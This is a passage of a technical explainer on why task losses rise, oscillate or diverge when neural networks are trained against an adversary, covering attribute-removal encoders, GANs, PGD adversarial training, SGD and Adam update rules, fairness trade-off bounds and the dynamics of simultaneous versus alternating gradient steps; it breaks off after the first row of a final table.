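# Why losses diverge when a model is trained against an adversary: optimisers, learning-rate ratios, and SGD versus Adam

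## How training against an adversary works

Training against an adversary means training a neural network on a task while a second learner, or a search procedure, works against its objective. Engineers use this approach to remove unwanted information from a model's internal representations, adapt a classifier from one kind of data to another, generate images, and harden classifiers against manipulated inputs. In ordinary training, a number called the loss measures how badly the network does on its examples, and an optimiser adjusts the network's parameters in small steps along the negative gradient, the direction in which the loss falls fastest. An adversary adds a second set of parameters, or a search, that works against this process, and the loss on the task itself may then rise and never come back down. Whether it does depends partly on the optimiser and on how fast each side learns.

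### An encoder, a task head and an adversary

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, built a network with an encoder, a task head and an adversary. The encoder (a one-layer LSTM, which processes a text word by word) turned each tweet into a list of numbers. The task head used those numbers to predict whether the tweet's sentiment was positive or negative. The adversary, a small network of the same shape as the task head, took the same numbers as input and predicted the race of the tweet's author, which the dataset's makers had inferred from location and wording. Race had no bearing on the task, and the data held equal shares of each class. Even so, when the encoder was trained on sentiment without an adversary, a new classifier could predict race from its output with 64.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

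Let θ stand for the parameters of the encoder and task head together, and φ for those of the adversary. T(θ) is the task loss, here the error on sentiment. A(θ, φ) is the adversary's loss, its error on race, and it depends on θ as well because the adversary reads what the encoder puts out. The joint objective is

f(θ, φ) = T(θ) − λ·A(θ, φ)

The encoder and task head minimise f, and the adversary maximises it. Because A has a minus sign in f, maximising f over φ is the same as minimising A, so the adversary learns to predict race as well as it can. The encoder lowers f by making A large. The adversarial weight λ sets how strongly the adversary's gradient acts on the encoder, and at λ = 0 the encoder learns only the task.

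Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) used this objective in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, where the adversary is a domain classifier that predicts which of two datasets an input came from. They implemented it by gradient reversal, which flips the sign of the adversary's gradient before it enters the encoder. In their update rules, λ multiplies both the adversary's own step and the gradient that reaches the encoder, while in Elazar and Goldberg's it multiplies only the latter. Under plain gradient descent, raising λ therefore speeds up the adversary in Ganin and colleagues' version but not in Elazar and Goldberg's.

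Training against an adversary need not make a model worse at its main task. In *Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations*, Li, Baldwin and Cohn (2018) set λ to 0.001 and trained a model to predict the ratings of online reviews while hiding the reviewers' gender, age and location. Its F1 score for ratings was 40.2, compared with 40.1 without the adversary, while a discriminator's accuracy at predicting reviewers' locations fell from 53.4% to 28.1%. Guessing would give 20%.

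### Generators and perturbed inputs

In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a generator G turns random noise z into synthetic data, and a discriminator D outputs the probability that a sample is real. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) gave the two networks one value function, the average of log D(x) over real data plus the average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over noise. The discriminator is trained to maximise this value and the generator to minimise it. The generator's loss serves as the task loss, but it uses no labels, and the generator learns only through the discriminator. With unlimited capacity, the game has one solution, in which the generated data match the real data, D equals ½ everywhere, and the value is −log 4, about −1.39. Early in training, however, the discriminator rejects poor samples so confidently that log(1 − D(G(z))) flattens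 and the generator gets little gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested that the generator maximise log D(G(z)) instead. This keeps the same fixed point, but the two losses no longer sum to zero. Their convergence proof depends on convexity and assumes that each network's function can be changed directly. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs warns that the proof does not cover real networks, which are trained by changing their parameters.

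Adversarial examples are inputs altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier fails. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained classifiers on such inputs. Their objective is to choose the classifier's parameters θ to minimise the average, over inputs x, of the largest loss that any permitted perturbation δ can produce on x + δ. This loss is the task loss, and the adversary maximises it directly, without a λ. The adversary is a search called projected gradient descent (PGD), not a network. For each image, it takes a few small steps to increase the loss, returning to the permitted range whenever a step leaves it. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the search took seven steps per image during training. It restarts from a random point at every batch, so the adversary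 carries nothing over from earlier batches and only the classifier has parameters that persist.

### The update rules

All the optimisers start from g, the gradient of a player's loss on the current small batch of data, and a learning rate η. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a step in proportion to the gradient:

θ ← θ − η·g

SGD with momentum steps along a running average m of past gradients:

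m ← β1·m + (1 − β1)·g

θ ← θ − η·m

Many software libraries leave out the factor (1 − β1). The same η then has 1/(1 − β1) times the effect, or ten times the effect at the common setting β1 = 0.9.

Adam keeps the average m and adds a second one, v, of the squared gradients, separately for each parameter:

v ← β2·v + (1 − β2)·g²

θ ← θ − η·m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Here m̂ = m/(1 − β1ᵗ) and v̂ = v/(1 − β2ᵗ) at step t, which corrects for the averages starting at zero. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) describes β1 and β2 as defining a memory. At the usual defaults of 0.9 and 0.999, the memory spans roughly ten steps for the gradient and a thousand for its square. The small constant ε keeps the division finite when v̂ is close to zero. Dividing by √v̂ makes Adam's step nearly independent of the gradient's scale. On the first step, m̂ equals the gradient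 g and √v̂ equals its absolute value, so with η = 0.001, parameters with gradients of 100 and 0.01 both move by about 0.001. SGD at that learning rate would move the first by 0.1 and the second by 0.00001.

With two players, one steps down the gradient of f and the other steps up it, a procedure called descent-ascent. (SGDA is descent-ascent with SGD; Adam descent-ascent is the same thing with Adam.) The players may have different learning rates. Let η be the main model's rate and τ the learning-rate ratio, so that the adversary's rate is τη. Under simultaneous updates both players compute their gradients at the same old point:

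θ⁺ = θ − η·∇θ f(θ, φ)

φ⁺ = φ + τη·∇φ f(θ, φ)

Under alternating updates the second player responds to the first player's new position:

φ⁺ = φ + τη·∇φ f(θ⁺, φ)

On the simplest contest, f = xy, simultaneous updates spiral outwards for ever, while alternating updates stay bounded but do not converge, as Lee, Cho and Yun (2024) note in *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization*. Nan and Iyengar (2025), in *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*, studied games whose players must keep their strategies within fixed limits. They proved that when such a game has an equilibrium away from the limits, the average of the alternating steps approaches it at a rate of 1/T after T steps. Their numerical analysis suggests a slower rate of 1/√T for simultaneous steps.

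Whether the model and its adversary update simultaneously or alternately depends on the setting. Gradient reversal updates all parameters together after one backward pass, and *Adversarial Representation Learning With Closed-Form Solvers* (2021) describes simultaneous steps as the plain method for training an encoder, a predictor and an adversary. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015) used alternating steps instead. Alternation is the norm for GANs, according to *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021), which adds that most of the theory treats simultaneous updates because they are easier to analyse. The original GAN algorithm allowed k discriminator steps for each generator step, with k = 1 in the experiments. PGD training also alternates, with several search steps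 before each classifier step.

### Where two players can come to rest

An ordinary training run aims at a minimum. The corresponding goal for two players is a saddle point, a pair (θ⋆, φ⋆) at which f is lowest in θ and highest in φ:

f(θ⋆, φ) ≤ f(θ⋆, φ⋆) ≤ f(θ, φ⋆)

If this holds for every θ and φ, the pair is a Nash equilibrium, and neither player can do better by changing only its own parameters. If it holds only for θ and φ close to the pair, the pair is a local Nash equilibrium, which is the most that gradient methods can be expected to find in a neural network. The definition extends to GANs whose two losses do not sum to zero, where it means that neither player can lower its own loss by making a small change alone.

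Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, give conditions that such a point must meet. Both gradients must vanish there, f must not curve downwards in any direction of θ, and it must not curve upwards in any direction of φ. They also showed that a smooth function may have no such point. One example is f = sin(x + y), with x minimising and y maximising. Wherever the gradient vanishes, f curves the same way in x as in y, so the point is either a minimum in both variables, which is worst for y, or a maximum in both, which is worst for x.

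The order of play also matters. Adversarial training and GANs are sequential games in their standard form, because the adversary responds to a model it can observe. Jin and colleagues give the example f = −x² + 5xy − y² at the origin, where x is chosen to minimise f and y to maximise it. With y held at zero, moving x away from zero lowers f, so the origin is not a local Nash equilibrium. But if y is chosen after x, any shift of x from zero raises f, so they call the origin a local minimax point.

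Which networks count as separate players also matters. *Domain Adversarial Training* (Acuna, Law and colleagues, 2022) treats the encoder, the task head and the domain classifier as three players, each with its own loss. The encoder and task head can then settle at a point where neither can improve alone, even though changing both together would lower the loss for both. Gradient reversal can also make the three networks cycle in periodic orbits instead of converging.

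### Five shapes of the task-loss curve

The mildest effect of adding an adversary to a run is a temporary rise in the task loss. The loss rises as the encoder gives up features that served both the task and the adversary, then falls as the encoder finds other features. The recovery can be slow. When Elazar and Goldberg attached five adversaries at once, accuracy on the main task stayed at chance for five epochs (full passes through the data) and began to climb only in the sixth.

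When the same network was trained against a single adversary, its sentiment accuracy peaked early, then dropped as the adversary's accuracy fell towards 50%. It ended at 64.7%, compared with 67.4% without an adversary. Accuracy tracks the loss only loosely, but this pattern fits a run whose loss has stabilised at a higher level. The objective itself may produce such a plateau, in which case changing the optimiser will not remove it.

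Bounded oscillation, in which the losses swing within a range without settling, is common in GANs. *A domain agnostic measure for monitoring and evaluating GANs* (Grnarova, Levy and colleagues, 2018) shows it for a convolutional GAN on CIFAR-10, where the loss curves give no clear sign of when the model has stopped improving. Heusel and colleagues reproduce an example from network-flow optimisation in which the parameters oscillated, repeatedly returning close to the solution, when the gradient errors were small, but typically moved away for good when the errors were large.

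That last case is runaway growth, or divergence in the strict sense, in which parameters or losses keep moving further from a solution. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, can grow without limit because the penalty keeps rising as a network becomes more confident in wrong answers.

The fifth shape is a jump to the loss that guessing would give. A classifier that ignores its input and gives every class equal probability has a cross-entropy of log k for k equally common classes, which is about 0.69 for two classes and 2.30 for ten. A curve that goes flat at that value is easy to identify. In Elazar and Goldberg's experiment, sentiment accuracy was exactly 50.0% at λ = 5, and with ten adversaries they could not train the main task at all. Mądry and colleagues saw the same failure in small networks under PGD training, which predicted one fixed class for every image even though ordinary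 training could make the same networks accurate. For the first few epochs, this failure looks identical to the slow recovery with five adversaries.

### Why the curves are hard to read

When a model is trained against an adversary, each player's loss depends on the other's skill, and every update by one changes the other's loss surface. So, unlike in ordinary training, a flat loss doesn't necessarily mean that learning has stalled or finished, and a rising loss doesn't necessarily mean that something is wrong.

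Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues (2020), in *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training*, showed on a toy dataset of points arranged in a ring that the loss curves of a failed run can resemble those of a successful one. They produced three outcomes by changing how often they updated the generator and the discriminator. Training converged when the two took equal turns. With fifteen discriminator steps per generator step, it ended in mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of sample. With fifteen generator steps per discriminator step, it diverged. In the successful run, the discriminator's loss fell while the generator's rose, and then both levelled off. The two failed runs showed similar curves, and the average losses in the diverging run were much lower than in the successful one.

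In adversarial training, a low loss can result from a weak attack rather than a robust network. When Mądry and colleagues trained their smaller CIFAR-10 network against a weak, one-step attack, the training loss fell to 0.0115, but the network classified no images correctly under the stronger PGD attack. Training against PGD instead left the loss at 1.11, roughly a hundred times higher, but the resulting network classified 43.7% of images correctly under PGD.

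The encoder's task loss T(θ) is easier to interpret because it compares predictions with fixed labels and doesn't depend on φ. If it rises, the network has become worse at its task, though the curve alone doesn't show whether this is a temporary adjustment or the start of a collapse. The combined objective f and the adversary's loss A are less reliable. Elazar and Goldberg's adversary predicted race with 49.0% accuracy after 50 epochs, which looked like complete success, but a new classifier of the same design, trained on the finished encoder's output, reached 56.0%. The encoder had learned to defeat one particular adversary without removing all the information about race.

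Training a fresh opponent against a frozen model is therefore a better test than watching the running losses. The duality gap, which Grnarova and colleagues proposed for GANs, measures how much the two players could gain in total if each in turn made its best move against a frozen opponent. It is zero at a Nash equilibrium. Finding the best moves exactly is intractable, so practitioners approximate them by gradient descent. If the gradients vanish at a point that is not an equilibrium, gradient descent stays there and the estimated gap is wrongly zero. At one such point of a two-variable test function, Sidheekh and colleagues obtained 0.00 with the standard estimate and 49.2 after slightly shifting the starting position.

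## When the objective itself raises the task loss

A task loss can rise and stay high even when the optimiser works perfectly. The encoder minimises f = T − λ·A, where T is the task loss, A is the adversary's loss and λ is the weight on A, and f may be lowest where T is well above its own minimum. This can happen because the task depends on the same information that the adversary is trained to predict, so hiding it reduces accuracy on the task. It can also happen because A has no upper limit, so the encoder can keep lowering f by increasing A, even while T grows.

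### The cost of hiding an attribute

Suppose two groups are the same size, a label is positive for 10% of one and 90% of the other, and the inputs determine the label perfectly. An unconstrained classifier can reach 100% accuracy. If the encoder hides group membership completely, no classifier that uses its output can exceed 60%.

This limit follows from a theorem that Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved for any binary label and binary attribute. The share of positives in a group is its base rate. When the encoder's output carries no information about the group, a classifier that reads it must predict "positive" equally often in both groups. The theorem states that

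Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |b₀ − b₁|

where Err₀ and Err₁ are the error rates in the two groups and b₀ and b₁ are their base rates. To see why, let p be the rate of positive predictions that the groups share. A classifier that labels 50% of a group positive when only 10% are positive must be wrong about at least 40% of that group. In general, each group's error rate is at least the gap between its base rate and p, and the two gaps together must cover the distance from b₀ to b₁. In the example, the errors sum to at least 0.8, so with groups of equal size the average error is at least 0.4.

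An encoder with only three output codes reaches the limit. In the 10% group, it gives code 1 to all the positives, code 2 to one in nine of the negatives, and code 3 to everyone else. In the 90% group, it gives code 2 to all the negatives, code 1 to one in nine of the positives, and code 3 to everyone else. Each code is equally common in both groups, so it carries no information about group membership. Codes 1 and 2 determine the label, but the 80% of people with code 3 are half positive and half negative, so a classifier can only guess their labels.

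The loss has a floor too. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, showed that completely hiding the attribute a raises the task's cross-entropy to at least |b₀ − b₁|·H(a), where H(a) is the attribute's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty. For two groups of equal size, H(a) is log 2, or 0.69, so the floor in the example is 0.8 × 0.69, or 0.55, compared with zero for an unconstrained classifier. Guessing would give 0.69, so a run that has found the best possible compromise can look almost like a collapse to chance. The floor is lower for less balanced groups, because the classifier can concentrate its errors on the smaller one. With a 90:10 split, it would be 0.26. For regression with squared error, the floor is the variance of the target times its squared correlation with the attribute, so a correlation of 0.5 gives a floor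 of a quarter of the variance. These limits concern what a representation can contain, so they hold for every optimiser.

Encoders rarely hide an attribute completely. Zhao and Gordon show that if the rates of positive predictions still differ between the groups, the lower bound on the summed errors falls by the size of that difference. In the example, if a difference of 0.3 remains, the errors sum to at least 0.5 and accuracy can reach 75%. A larger λ should therefore raise the task error gradually, as the difference shrinks.

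### Measured effects of the adversarial weight

Zhao and Gordon tested this on Adult, a dataset of US census records, by training a network to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 while an adversary tried to predict gender. The base rates were 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, a difference of 0.197. They changed only λ, keeping the optimiser, learning rate and number of epochs the same. The last column below gives the theoretical floor, which is 0.197 minus the measured difference in positive predictions.

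| λ | Overall error | Sum of group errors | Difference in positive predictions | Floor on sum of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.190 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

Raising λ to 5 removed most of the difference between men and women and increased overall error by 0.9 percentage points. Raising it from 5 to 50 added another 3.5 points of error but only reduced the difference from 0.032 to 0.028. Over that range, the floor rose by 0.004 and the summed errors by 0.065, so the difference in base rates cannot account for the increase. The encoder may have discarded information that had little to do with gender, or training may have become less stable. The experiment used a single learning rate, so it cannot separate these explanations.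 For comparison, a classifier that predicted "below $50,000" for everyone would be wrong about 25% of the time.

A trade-off can also arise when the base rates are equal. In *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks*, Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer (2016) trained a classifier to separate two clouds of points in a plane, one of which moved up or down by a random amount Z. The classes were equally common at every value of Z, so the base-rate floor was zero. But the points were easier to separate when the shift was large and upward, so an accurate classifier's scores carried information about Z. When they attached an adversary to a classifier they had already trained, the task loss and the adversary's loss both rose at first, and the task loss later began to fall. The adversary's loss approached 1.419, the loss from predicting Z using only its overall distribution. The combined objective never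 reached the value that a perfectly accurate and independent classifier would have given. A similar trade-off may explain some of the accuracy that Elazar and Goldberg's network lost on sentiment.

A classifier with a higher task loss can be more useful. In a second experiment, Louppe and colleagues trained a classifier to pick out a rare kind of particle jet in simulated collider data, and trained an adversary to detect whether other collisions had overlapped with the event. They scored each classifier by the statistical significance of a new-particle discovery made with it, allowing for uncertainty about the overlap. The best score rose from about 7 without an adversary to 7.8 at λ = 10, then fell at λ = 500 because the classifier lost too much accuracy.

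### A reward with no upper limit

The second cause is easiest to see with a logistic adversary, which multiplies the features h from the encoder by weights w to get a score s = w·h. Let the attribute a be +1 or −1, and let m = a·s be the adversary's margin. A large positive margin means that the adversary is confidently right, and a large negative one that it is confidently wrong. Its cross-entropy is

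A = log(1 + e^(−m))

This approaches zero when the adversary is confidently right. When it is confidently wrong, A is close to −m and has no upper limit. The gradient with respect to the features is

∇h A = −a·σ(−m)·w

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) lies between 0 and 1. Gradient reversal makes the encoder climb this gradient. If the features could move freely, one step would be

h ← h − ηλ·a·σ(−m)·w

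and the margin would fall by ηλ·σ(−m)·‖w‖². The factor σ(−m) is 0.007 at a margin of 5, 0.5 at zero and 0.993 at −5. The push on the features is therefore weakest when the adversary is confidently right and strongest when the encoder has already fooled it. Against a fixed adversary, the margin keeps falling by nearly ηλ‖w‖² per step, and the features grow in proportion to the number of steps. In ordinary classification the opposite happens: the push fades as the classifier becomes confidently right, so growth slows down.

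The task head takes the same growing features as input. Suppose it is also logistic, with weights v in the same direction as w, and take an example whose label and attribute have the same sign. The task gradient and the reversed gradient then push the features in opposite directions. The size of the task gradient never exceeds ‖v‖, while that of the reversed gradient approaches λ‖w‖. Once both heads are confidently wrong, the reversed gradient is stronger whenever λ‖w‖ is larger than ‖v‖, and the task loss climbs steadily for as long as the weights stay fixed. If v were at right angles to w, moving the features along w would not change the task head's output.

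But the weights do change, which can make matters worse. The adversary's gradient with respect to w is proportional to h, and the features' gradient is proportional to w, so as either grows, the other takes larger steps. In *Learning Anonymized Representations with Adversarial Neural Networks*, Feutry, Piantanida and colleagues (2018) first used an objective like that of Ganin and colleagues to hide people's identities, and found that training was unstable and the trade-off between anonymity and accuracy poor. They point out that the negative of the adversary's cross-entropy has no lower bound, which can lead to very large gradients.

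The encoder's reward is limited if the adversary keeps up with it. Louppe and colleagues show that, for any fixed classifier, the best possible adversary's loss equals the remaining uncertainty about the attribute, which cannot exceed the attribute's entropy. The entropy of a balanced binary attribute is 0.69. If A is well above this value during training, the adversary is doing worse than it would by ignoring its input, and the encoder is gaining both from any information it hides and from the adversary's slowness. Whether the adversary can keep up depends largely on the learning-rate ratio.

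Limiting the size of the gradients may not be enough. *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator* (2024) studies a different contest, in which an attacker alters training data so that classifiers trained on it fail. The paper reports that the gradients exploded when the attacker's reward was ordinary cross-entropy. Clipping the gradient norm at 10 did not make the classifier's loss converge, but switching to a reward with an upper bound did. Clipping shortens each step but leaves the cross-entropy reward without an upper bound.

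### Losses with a limit

Several methods keep the adversary's loss and change only what the encoder minimises. The table compares them for the logistic adversary, with each push in units of λ‖w‖. A positive push lowers the adversary's margin and a negative one raises it.

| Encoder's loss | Push at margin 5 (confidently right) | Push at margin 0 (undecided) | Push at margin −5 (confidently wrong) | Lowest possible loss |
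|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | 0.007 | 0.5 | 0.993 | None |
| Flipped labels | 0.993 | 0.5 | 0.007 | 0 |
| Confusion | 0.493 | 0 | −0.493 | 0.69 |
| Entropy | 0.033 | 0 | −0.033 | 0 |

With the reversed loss, as with the original GAN loss, a confident adversary therefore leaves the encoder with almost no gradient. Edwards and Storkey add that an adversary that is too weak gives uninformative gradients.

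With flipped labels, the encoder minimises the adversary's cross-entropy on the wrong answers, log(1 + e^m). Goodfellow and colleagues made the same change for GAN generators, and Ganin and colleagues noted that it would also work in their method. *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* (Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues, 2017) points to its stronger gradients. The evidence that it stabilises training is modest. *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2018) reports that switching from gradient reversal to alternating updates with flipped labels helped in some initial experiments, but recommends trying both.

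The drawback is that the encoder still does best when the adversary is confidently wrong. A confidently wrong binary classifier holds as much information as a confidently right one, so it can recover just by reversing its answers. Tzeng and colleagues (2017) warn that this leads to oscillation when the features of both datasets are changing. They avoided it by freezing the encoder for the first dataset and training a separate one for the second, so that only one set of features changed, as in a GAN. With a single shared encoder, as in gradient reversal, both sets change.

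*Simultaneous Deep Transfer Across Domains and Tasks* (Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues, 2015) uses a confusion loss, which trains the encoder to make the adversary predict equal probabilities for every class. With two classes, this loss is the average of the adversary's losses on the true and the flipped labels. It is lowest when the two probabilities are equal, and it pulls the features back if they go past that point. The paper used it with alternating updates and a small λ of 0.01. However, the encoder gets no gradient when the adversary predicts equal probabilities, even if it does so only because it has not yet learned to find the attribute.

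Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, maximise the entropy of the adversary's prediction instead. In their three-class example, where the first class is correct, predictions of (0.33, 0.17, 0.5) and (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) give the correct class the same probability. The reversed loss therefore scores them equally, although the first prediction reveals more. The entropy loss scores the second better. Like the confusion loss, it does not use the true attribute, but its gradient almost vanishes when the adversary is confident in either direction, so it is weak where the confusion loss is strong. In a toy model with one weight per network and the task predictor's weight held at zero, the encoder and adversary circled under the reversed loss but settled under the entropy loss. They settled under both losses when Roy and Boddeti gave the adversary a different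 form.

Feutry and colleagues kept cross-entropy but penalised the absolute difference between the adversary's loss and the loss of a random guess, so the encoder gains nothing from making the adversary worse than chance. Because the penalty depends on average losses, it can still fail to distinguish the two predictions in the three-class example.

The measured advantage of these losses is less certain than the mathematics. On a set of face photographs, Roy and Boddeti report 89% accuracy at identifying people with either loss. An adversary could identify the direction of the lighting 57% of the time with the reversed loss, a figure taken from earlier work, and 40% with the entropy loss. On German credit records, they report task accuracy of 86.3% with the entropy loss and 74.4% with the reversed loss. But *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (Klein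 and Nabi, 2025) lists the entropy loss at 57% on lighting and 72% task accuracy on the credit records, which removes the advantage in both cases. On Adult, Roy and Boddeti found that an adversary could predict gender with 65.5% accuracy after entropy training and 67.7% after reversed training. Always guessing "male" would do about as well as either, since 67.3% of the people in the data are men.

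Bounding the loss does not remove a real trade-off between doing the task and hiding information. Klein and Nabi tested a variant that concentrates the confusion on the classes that are hardest to tell apart. The task was to sort images into 20 broad categories while hiding which of 100 narrower classes each image belonged to. Their encoder allowed 82% accuracy on the categories, and an adversary identified the class 16% of the time, compared with 1% for random guessing. Each category contains five classes, so getting the category right 82% of the time and then guessing among its classes would already give 16%.

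### Testing for a trade-off

A smaller learning rate should not remove a rise in task loss caused by a trade-off. The learning rate changes the path that training takes, but not where the gradients of f vanish or how much information an encoder can keep while hiding the attribute. If an engineer divides both players' learning rates by ten, which keeps their ratio the same, and trains for ten times as many steps, the task loss should plateau at about the same value. If the loss comes back down instead, the steps were too large. With an unlimited reward, the loss still rises at the smaller learning rate, but more slowly and without a plateau, and replacing the reversed loss with a bounded one should stop the rise.

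The height of the plateau provides a second check. When the inputs determine both the label y and the attribute a, and both are binary, Zhao and colleagues show that a better representation must exist if

I(a;h)/I(a;y) + H(y|h)/(|b₀ − b₁|·H(a)) > 1

The first term is the information that the features reveal about the attribute, as a share of what the label alone reveals. The second is the lowest task loss possible with those features, as a share of the lowest possible when the attribute is completely hidden. In the example with base rates of 10% and 90%, suppose the first term and the task loss are both 0.5. The sum is 0.5 + 0.5/0.55, or about 1.4, so another encoder could reach a lower task loss without revealing any more about the attribute. The trade-off would then explain only part of the rise in task loss.

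## Why two gradient learners circle or diverge

Training can fail to converge even when the loss is bounded and there is no trade-off. Each player's update changes the other's loss surface, so the pair can circle a solution instead of reaching it, and steps of finite size can move them further away with each cycle. This is easiest to see with plain gradient steps, no noise and the same learning rate η for both players.

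### Simultaneous steps spiral outwards

In the game f(x, y) = xy, one player changes the number x to lower f and the other changes y to raise it. The only solution is x = y = 0. The gradient of f is y in the x direction and x in the y direction, so a simultaneous step is

x⁺ = x − ηy

y⁺ = y + ηx

Squaring both lines and adding them cancels the cross terms, which leaves

(x⁺)² + (y⁺)² = (1 + η²)·(x² + y²)

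Each step therefore multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + η²), whatever the starting point. With η = 0.1 the factor is only 1.005, but over 1,000 steps the distance grows about 145 times. The players circle the solution roughly once every 63 steps, and f swings between positive and negative values on each lap. Because f is the product of x and y, its swings grow with the square of the distance, so over the same 1,000 steps they become about 21,000 times larger.

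Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019) explain the divergence geometrically in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*. With infinitely small steps, the players would move around a circle centred on the solution. A finite step follows the tangent to that circle, so it always ends outside the circle.

Lowering the learning rate slows the spiral but does not reverse it. With η = 0.01, the distance grows by 5% in 1,000 steps. But each step is also a tenth as long as with η = 0.1, so travelling as far round the circle takes 10,000 steps, over which the distance grows by 65%. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020) point out in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms* that if η shrinks in proportion to 1/t at step t, the total growth is finite, but the players end up on a circle whose size depends on where they started. Adam does not solve the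 problem either. Feng, Ou and Wang (2026) prove in *Understanding Dynamics of Adam in Zero-Sum Games* that Adam descent-ascent diverges on games of this kind whatever its settings.

The Dirac-GAN, a very small GAN, shows the same behaviour. Every real data point is zero, the generator outputs a single number θ, and the discriminator scores an input x as φx. *Discretization Drift in Two-Player Games* (Rosca, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses it to show that θ² + φ² stays constant under infinitely small steps but rises with every simultaneous step of finite size. Near the solution, the usual logistic loss gives gradients half as large as those of xy, so with η = 0.1 the distance from the solution grows by a factor of about 3.5 in 1,000 steps, compared with 145 for xy.

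When each player has many parameters, the corresponding game is f = xᵀBy, where the matrix B contains the strength of the interaction between each parameter of one player and each parameter of the other. The fastest-growing part of the distance is then multiplied by √(1 + η²σ²) at each step, where σ is the largest singular value of B, a measure of the strongest interaction. With σ = 10 and η = 0.1, the factor is 1.41, so this part doubles every two steps.

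### Alternating steps stay in orbit

With alternating steps, the second update becomes

y⁺ = y + ηx⁺

The quantity x² + y² − ηxy then stays the same after every step. Bailey and colleagues proved a general version of this for players with many parameters and different learning rates. As long as η is below 2, the points that share one value of this quantity lie on an ellipse, so the players cannot diverge. With η = 0.1, their distance from the solution never exceeds its starting value by more than about 5%. But the ellipse does not pass through the solution, so they never reach it.

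Bailey and colleagues also showed that alternating steps preserve volume. If many runs start from points that fill a region, the region changes shape at each step but keeps its size. Simultaneous steps on f = xy enlarge the region by a factor of 1 + η² each time. A theorem of Poincaré's then implies that almost every run with alternating steps returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, so the loss on a game like this would repeat nearly the same pattern for ever.

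With alternating steps, the average position approaches the solution. Since x changes by −ηy at each step, the sum of the y values over T steps is (x₀ − x_T)/η. Alternating steps keep x_T bounded, so the average of y shrinks in proportion to 1/T. With simultaneous steps, x_T grows and this argument fails. For games with limits on each player's strategy, Nan and Iyengar add a rule that halves the learning rate whenever the accumulated error terms exceed a fixed bound. These guarantees apply only to the average over the run. The parameters at the last step, which an engineer would normally keep, may be as far from the solution as at the start.

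### How curvature limits the learning rate

In most games each player's objective also curves in its own parameters, which can pull the players inwards. A simple case is

f(x, y) = ½ax² + bxy − ½ay²

The first term pulls x towards zero, the last pulls y towards zero, and the middle term makes them circle. Whether they settle depends on a, b and η.

The general tool for answering this is the game Jacobian J, which records how a small change in either player's parameters alters both players' updates. Near an equilibrium, the main model θ moves along −∇θ f and the adversary φ along +∇φ f, so the entries of J are second derivatives of f:

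| | Small change in θ | Small change in φ |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on θ's update | −∇²θθ f | −∇²θφ f |
| Effect on φ's update | +∇²φθ f | +∇²φφ f |

The matrix splits into a symmetric part S, made of the diagonal entries, and an antisymmetric part A, made of the off-diagonal entries. S describes each player optimising alone, and A describes their interaction. If A were zero, the players would have two separate optimisation problems. Feng and colleagues argue that A is the larger part in typical zero-sum games.

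Let δ be the players' displacement from the equilibrium. A simultaneous step changes it to approximately

δ⁺ = (I + ηJ)·δ

where I is the identity matrix. For f above, J has the eigenvalues −a ± ib. The real part −a pulls the players inwards, and the imaginary part b produces the rotation. Each step multiplies the squared distance by

|1 + η(−a + ib)|² = (1 − ηa)² + η²b² = 1 − 2ηa + η²(a² + b²)

This is less than 1 only if

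η < 2a/(a² + b²)

With a = 0, the limit is zero, so no learning rate works for xy. With a = 1 and b = 10, the limit is 2/101, or 0.0198. At η = 0.01, the distance shrinks to 0.7% of its starting value in 1,000 steps. At η = 0.02, just above the limit, it grows by 22% over the same number of steps. At η = 0.1, it grows by about 35% on every step.

Minimisation does not have this problem with rotation, because its matrix of second derivatives is symmetric and so has real eigenvalues. If the largest had the same size as −1 ± 10i, about 10.05, the learning rate could be as high as 2/10.05, or 0.199, which is ten times the limit in the game. Halving a from 1 to 0.5 in the game also roughly halves that limit, whereas halving the curvature in a shallow direction in minimisation slows progress there without lowering the maximum learning rate.

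A real pair of networks has many eigenvalues, and η must be below the limit for each of them. One pair of directions with fast rotation and little curvature can therefore make the whole run unstable. The calculation is exact everywhere for a quadratic f, but for neural networks it holds only close to an equilibrium, where a quadratic approximates f well.

Alternating steps raise the limit in this example to 2/(a + b), or 0.182, which is nine times the limit for simultaneous steps. The table shows the long-run factor by which the distance changes per step when a = 1 and b = 10, and the factor for the same curvature without interaction.

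| η | No interaction (b = 0) | Alternating | Simultaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.995 |
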